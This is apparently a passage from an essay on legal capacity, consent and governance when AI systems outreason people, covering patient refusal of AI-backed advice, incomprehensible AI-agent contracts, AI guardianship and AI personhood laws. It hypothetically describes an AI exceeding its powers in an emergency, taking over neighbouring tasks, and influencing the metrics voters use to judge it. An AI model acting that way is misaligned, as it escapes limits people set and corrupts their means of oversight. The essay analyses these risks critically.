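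Suppose a singer refuses an operation that would take her natural voice, and an AI system predicts survival better than she does. Under a relative rule, which compares her with the system, her refusal would not count. Under the functional rule, the decision is hers if she can understand that refusing raises her risk of dying within five years from 10% to 40%, and weigh that against losing her voice. The system's accuracy makes those figures more reliable, but it does not determine how much risk keeping her voice is worth. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft about how people might cede control, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, so the singer can trust the forecast without giving up the decision.

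*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents both sides of the debate over whether the patient must also know how the system reached its forecast. Some argue that informed consent has only ever required patients to know a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Others reply that doctors show patients more respect when they can explain how they arrived at a diagnosis. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* warns that consent may be invalid if experts cannot follow the AI's reasoning. This concern applies to patients who agree to treatment. If the reasoning is too obscure for valid consent, the surgeon has no permission to operate, so obscurity cannot justify overriding a refusal.

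A machine might also predict what she will come to value. Suppose it reports that 95% of similar patients were later glad they had the operation. Her doctor should tell her, because this is relevant to her choice. But if she refuses the operation, she might be just as glad five years later that she kept her voice, and a prediction that she would come to approve of the operation does not give her doctor permission to perform it.

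The case would be harder if she refused because she thought the figures were wrong. Distrust of a machine is not a delusion, but doctors might be tempted to treat it as a symptom as the machine's record improved. C's psychiatrist made a similar mistake when her belief that he would soon die influenced her view of whether he could decide.

A right to refuse AI is also of little use if there is no alternative. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, many respondents thought that patients with capacity should be able to reject AI in their care, even if that choice is unwise. Some wondered what would happen if AI became standard and staff lost the skill to work without it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* treats the right as meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. One participant in *Barriers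 and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, discussing choices made for someone else, felt "kind of forced" to accept AI if no person could do the job. The singer can refuse the operation, but if AI also plans all radiotherapy, she can avoid AI only by going untreated.

### A contract and a vote that nobody understands

Contract law requires fairly little understanding. In *Goins v. McLoud* (1950), the North Carolina Supreme Court required people to know what they are doing, but not to be able to act wisely or drive a good bargain. In *Gibbons v. Wright* (1954), the High Court of Australia required each party to be able to understand the general meaning of a document when it is explained. According to the law firm Humphreys, an English judge held in *Fehily v Atkinson* (2016) that people may rely on advisers if they can recognize that they need advice, find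 and instruct a suitable adviser, and make decisions based on the advice.

These rules can be applied to very complex arrangements. Suppose the electrician joins a pension scheme in which AI agents trade with one another thousands of times a second. No human can follow the trades, but he knows that he will pay £300 a month and probably receive between £900 and £1,300 a month from the age of 67, that he could lose a third of his savings in a bad decade, and that he can leave with a month's notice. He understands the scheme's general purport, so he has capacity to join it.

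Now suppose the contract's terms keep changing, and what he owes depends on conditions nobody can explain to him. His AI adviser tells him to sign. He can obey that advice but cannot make a decision based on it, so under the 2016 test he, like every other human, seems to lack capacity for this contract.

That need not lead to guardianship. In *Gibbons*, two sisters had signed documents that changed how they owned land in Hobart, and a jury found that neither could understand them. Another co-owner, who stood to gain if the documents had no effect, asked the courts to treat them as void. The judges refused because such documents are at most voidable, meaning they stand unless the person who did not understand them, or that person's representative, cancels them. If a court applied this rule to the electrician, he might be able to escape the contract while the pension company remained bound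 by it. Companies would then have a reason to offer terms that people can understand.

A legislature that wanted the incomprehensible contracts to continue could instead appoint AI guardians to sign them. The blog Art With Code describes a future where guardianship laws expand because the economy has become too fast and complex for people to follow. Only those who can think at superhuman speed get a licence to manage property, and humans become "protected wards" of the state. This is speculation without evidence, but courts already appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their property, so the first step would not need a new kind of law.

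A rule that every adult has capacity would rule out the guardians but might hold the electrician to the contract, since legal capacity includes duties. He could lose his house through an agreement that nobody could explain. The UN committee would offer him support in deciding, but support cannot help much when the supporter does not understand the agreement either. Making such contracts unenforceable against people would protect him better and leave everyone's legal capacity intact.

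*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an imagined AI system with limited powers that human institutions can suspend and must periodically reauthorise. Suppose citizens vote every five years on whether such a system should continue to run the electricity grid. Nobody could vote if they had to understand how the system runs the grid, but nearly every adult could if they only had to understand what a vote is and what each answer would do.

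Voters might still have little control over the system. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to inspect a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could inspect all of it and still not follow. Better tools would fix only opacity. Voters could judge the system by results such as blackouts and bills, much as legislators judge central banks by inflation. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but warns that the system may change so much that nobody can tell how the grid would have fared without it, and that it could influence the figures voters use to judge it.

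### How protection could fail without any law about intelligence

People could lose control of their affairs under laws that never mention intelligence. Wikler's enhanced majority caused this by making ordinary life too complicated for everyone else, and machines could do the same faster. Kolt expects AI agents to make contracts, go to court, and help write and enforce the law. Once most contracts are between AI agents, keeping the terms readable for humans becomes an extra cost that companies may stop paying unless the law requires it.

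Judges could also raise the level of understanding they require, as they could for the nurse in Wikler's town. A surgeon might foresee five important consequences of removing a larynx, while a superhuman system might foresee four hundred. If a judge required the singer to understand all four hundred, she would fail the test. The rule in *JB* protects her as long as everyone with full capacity is human, but it would not if AI systems became legal persons and a judge compared her with them. No judge has suggested such a comparison, but the possibility is a reason to define full capacity by what humans can do before giving any machine legal personality.

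People may keep every formal right while machines make the decisions that matter. Rost argues that a power to override a system means little if people lack the practical ability to use it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, but did not let it determine the sentence. A judge can follow that rule only while she can form her own view.

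Rost describes three ways in which limited authority could grow:

- Legislators who see a system do one job well hand it another, by ordinary democratic votes.
- In an emergency the system exceeds its powers, and people approve afterwards because it worked.
- The system's task overlaps with others, so it takes those over to coordinate them.

Humans could be disempowered without anyone intending it. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls this the "Phase 2" problem because it remains after engineers have given AI systems the right goals. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, adds that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to a superintelligent system. Even a perfectly obedient machine might therefore leave its owners with little real control.

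### Arguments for and against deferring to machines

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends a mild form of deference. His "Choice Engines" are AI tools that supply missing information and help people overcome biases, such as a tendency to make choices that leave them worse off later. Someone choosing a car could follow the tool's recommendation or ignore it. Sunstein thinks such tools can help people while preserving their autonomy.

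In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that people could keep the right to ignore advice but lose the ability to judge it. John Stuart Mill argued that people know their own circumstances best, which may stop being true when an AI system knows their habits and medical history better than they do. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement only by making choices. McCord cites a 2025 study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This makes it more plausible that people lose judgement when they stop making their own choices, though one study of schoolwork does not show that adults would forget how to run their lives.

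If McCord is right, deference to machines creates a problem for the functional test, which measures what a person can do now. A woman who had followed a machine's advice on money for twenty years might fail a test she would once have passed. A court could then take the decision away from her because of an incapacity the machine had helped cause.

Philipp Koralus draws a similar distinction in a speech published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026). He accepts that people who leave more of their thinking to AI may get more done, but warns that at some point the judgement is no longer theirs, and they have switched on "autocomplete for life". *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI system may resist what a person says they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who should define flourishing. Under English law, human carers may overrule someone for their own good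 only if that person cannot make the decision. This rule would answer the first question equally well if the carer were a machine.

Bentham's Bulldog defends a much larger transfer of power. He expects future AI systems to be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, and wants to give them most high-stakes decisions once they are reliably aligned with human goals and have proved themselves on less important work. He does not think this would wrong the people who lost political control. He argues that few object to keeping children from voting, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. He would also let humans keep full control of the solar system while AI systems directed the rest of the universe.

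Neither comparison fully supports his argument. Children gain the vote when they grow up, and the adults who exclude them were once children, whereas humans would never outgrow their exclusion and no machine would have experienced it. The cancer example supports leaving research to experts, but a patient can still refuse the treatments they develop. A reader's comment on the piece in the Forethought newsletter distinguishes collective political power from agency over one's own life. Most people already have little political power, and the reader thinks they could have more agency over their own lives than they do today, even without control of the state. That is possible, but they would have no way to defend their private choices or the promise about the solar system if the system in charge stopped honoring them.

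### Does the precedent survive without equals?

Lawmakers and judges developed the rules on legal capacity when people dealt with others of roughly similar ability and humans held all political power. Machines far more intelligent than humans could end both conditions.

Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, evaluate how well their rulers perform, and contest what they do. In existing institutions, one of these checks can fail while the others still work. For example, a central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her. If the ruler is vastly more intelligent than everyone else, all three checks fail together.

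One might object that Rost assumes his conclusion, since he tests a superhuman ruler by standards that only comparable minds can meet. He replies that the standards are not biased, because they give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. This shows that the standards distinguish between institutions, but not that someone who cares only about good outcomes, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests one might, has to accept those standards.

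The argument for leaving personal decisions to the people they affect depends less on minds being similar. The singer's choice requires the same understanding whether her doctor is slightly or enormously more intelligent than she is. Her voice matters to her life in either case, and Mill's point about practice applies even more when the adviser is hard to resist. But Wikler's argument, which rests on people's fallibility about what is good for someone else, is weaker here, as it was with the enhanced majority.

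Reciprocity also becomes a weaker reason to protect human legal capacity. The people who write capacity laws may one day have dementia or a brain injury, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful that a machine lacks if it cannot expect to be judged by those laws. Rawls's claim that those who can give justice are owed it would still cover humans, but only for a machine that wanted fair terms with them.

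The loss of political power is more dangerous, because good reasons have often failed to protect people without it. Jefferson's principle did little for the people he enslaved, and Carrie Buck lost in the Supreme Court. But C and Daryl Atkins were prisoners when judges ruled in their favour. Their cases show that powerless people can win if those in power accept that they are bound by the law. This suggests that the precedent would protect humans only if the machines, or whoever controls them, also accepted it, though no history can confirm this. People should therefore build such limits into AI systems and the law while they can still enforce them.

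### Intelligence does not give machines legal standing

Just as low intelligence does not remove a person's legal standing, high intelligence does not by itself give a machine standing. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes two reasons for recognising legal persons. One is practical. Lawmakers make corporations legal persons so that they can own property and answer for debts, and a company's intelligence does not affect its legal personality. New Zealand has given legal personality to a river. The other reason is moral worth, which is why the law recognises every human being. American courts acknowledged the intelligence of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, but refused to treat them as persons because they could not bear duties, though critics pointed out that infants cannot bear duties either.

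Chesterman concludes that states could make AI systems legal persons but have no duty to, and for now should not. A self-driving car with legal personality might be held liable for a crash but own nothing to pay the victims with. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) argues against letting people marry even a reliable superintelligence, because marriage makes each partner vulnerable to the other and joins families. More intelligence would not make a machine vulnerable in this way or give it a family.

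Four American states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have passed laws against AI personhood, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho's law also excludes animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. Its legislators were therefore not ranking candidates by ability. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored an Ohio bill, said that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Two critics writing for News From The States agreed with him about the donkey, but objected that his bill would also decide by statute whether machines can have feelings.

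The critics have the better argument on that point, since legislators can decide who may own property but cannot settle by vote what a machine experiences. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also complains that such laws close the question of personhood permanently, which is an exaggeration because a later legislature can repeal them. Setting a date to review the ban would make repeal easier without requiring anyone to decide now what evidence could justify a change.
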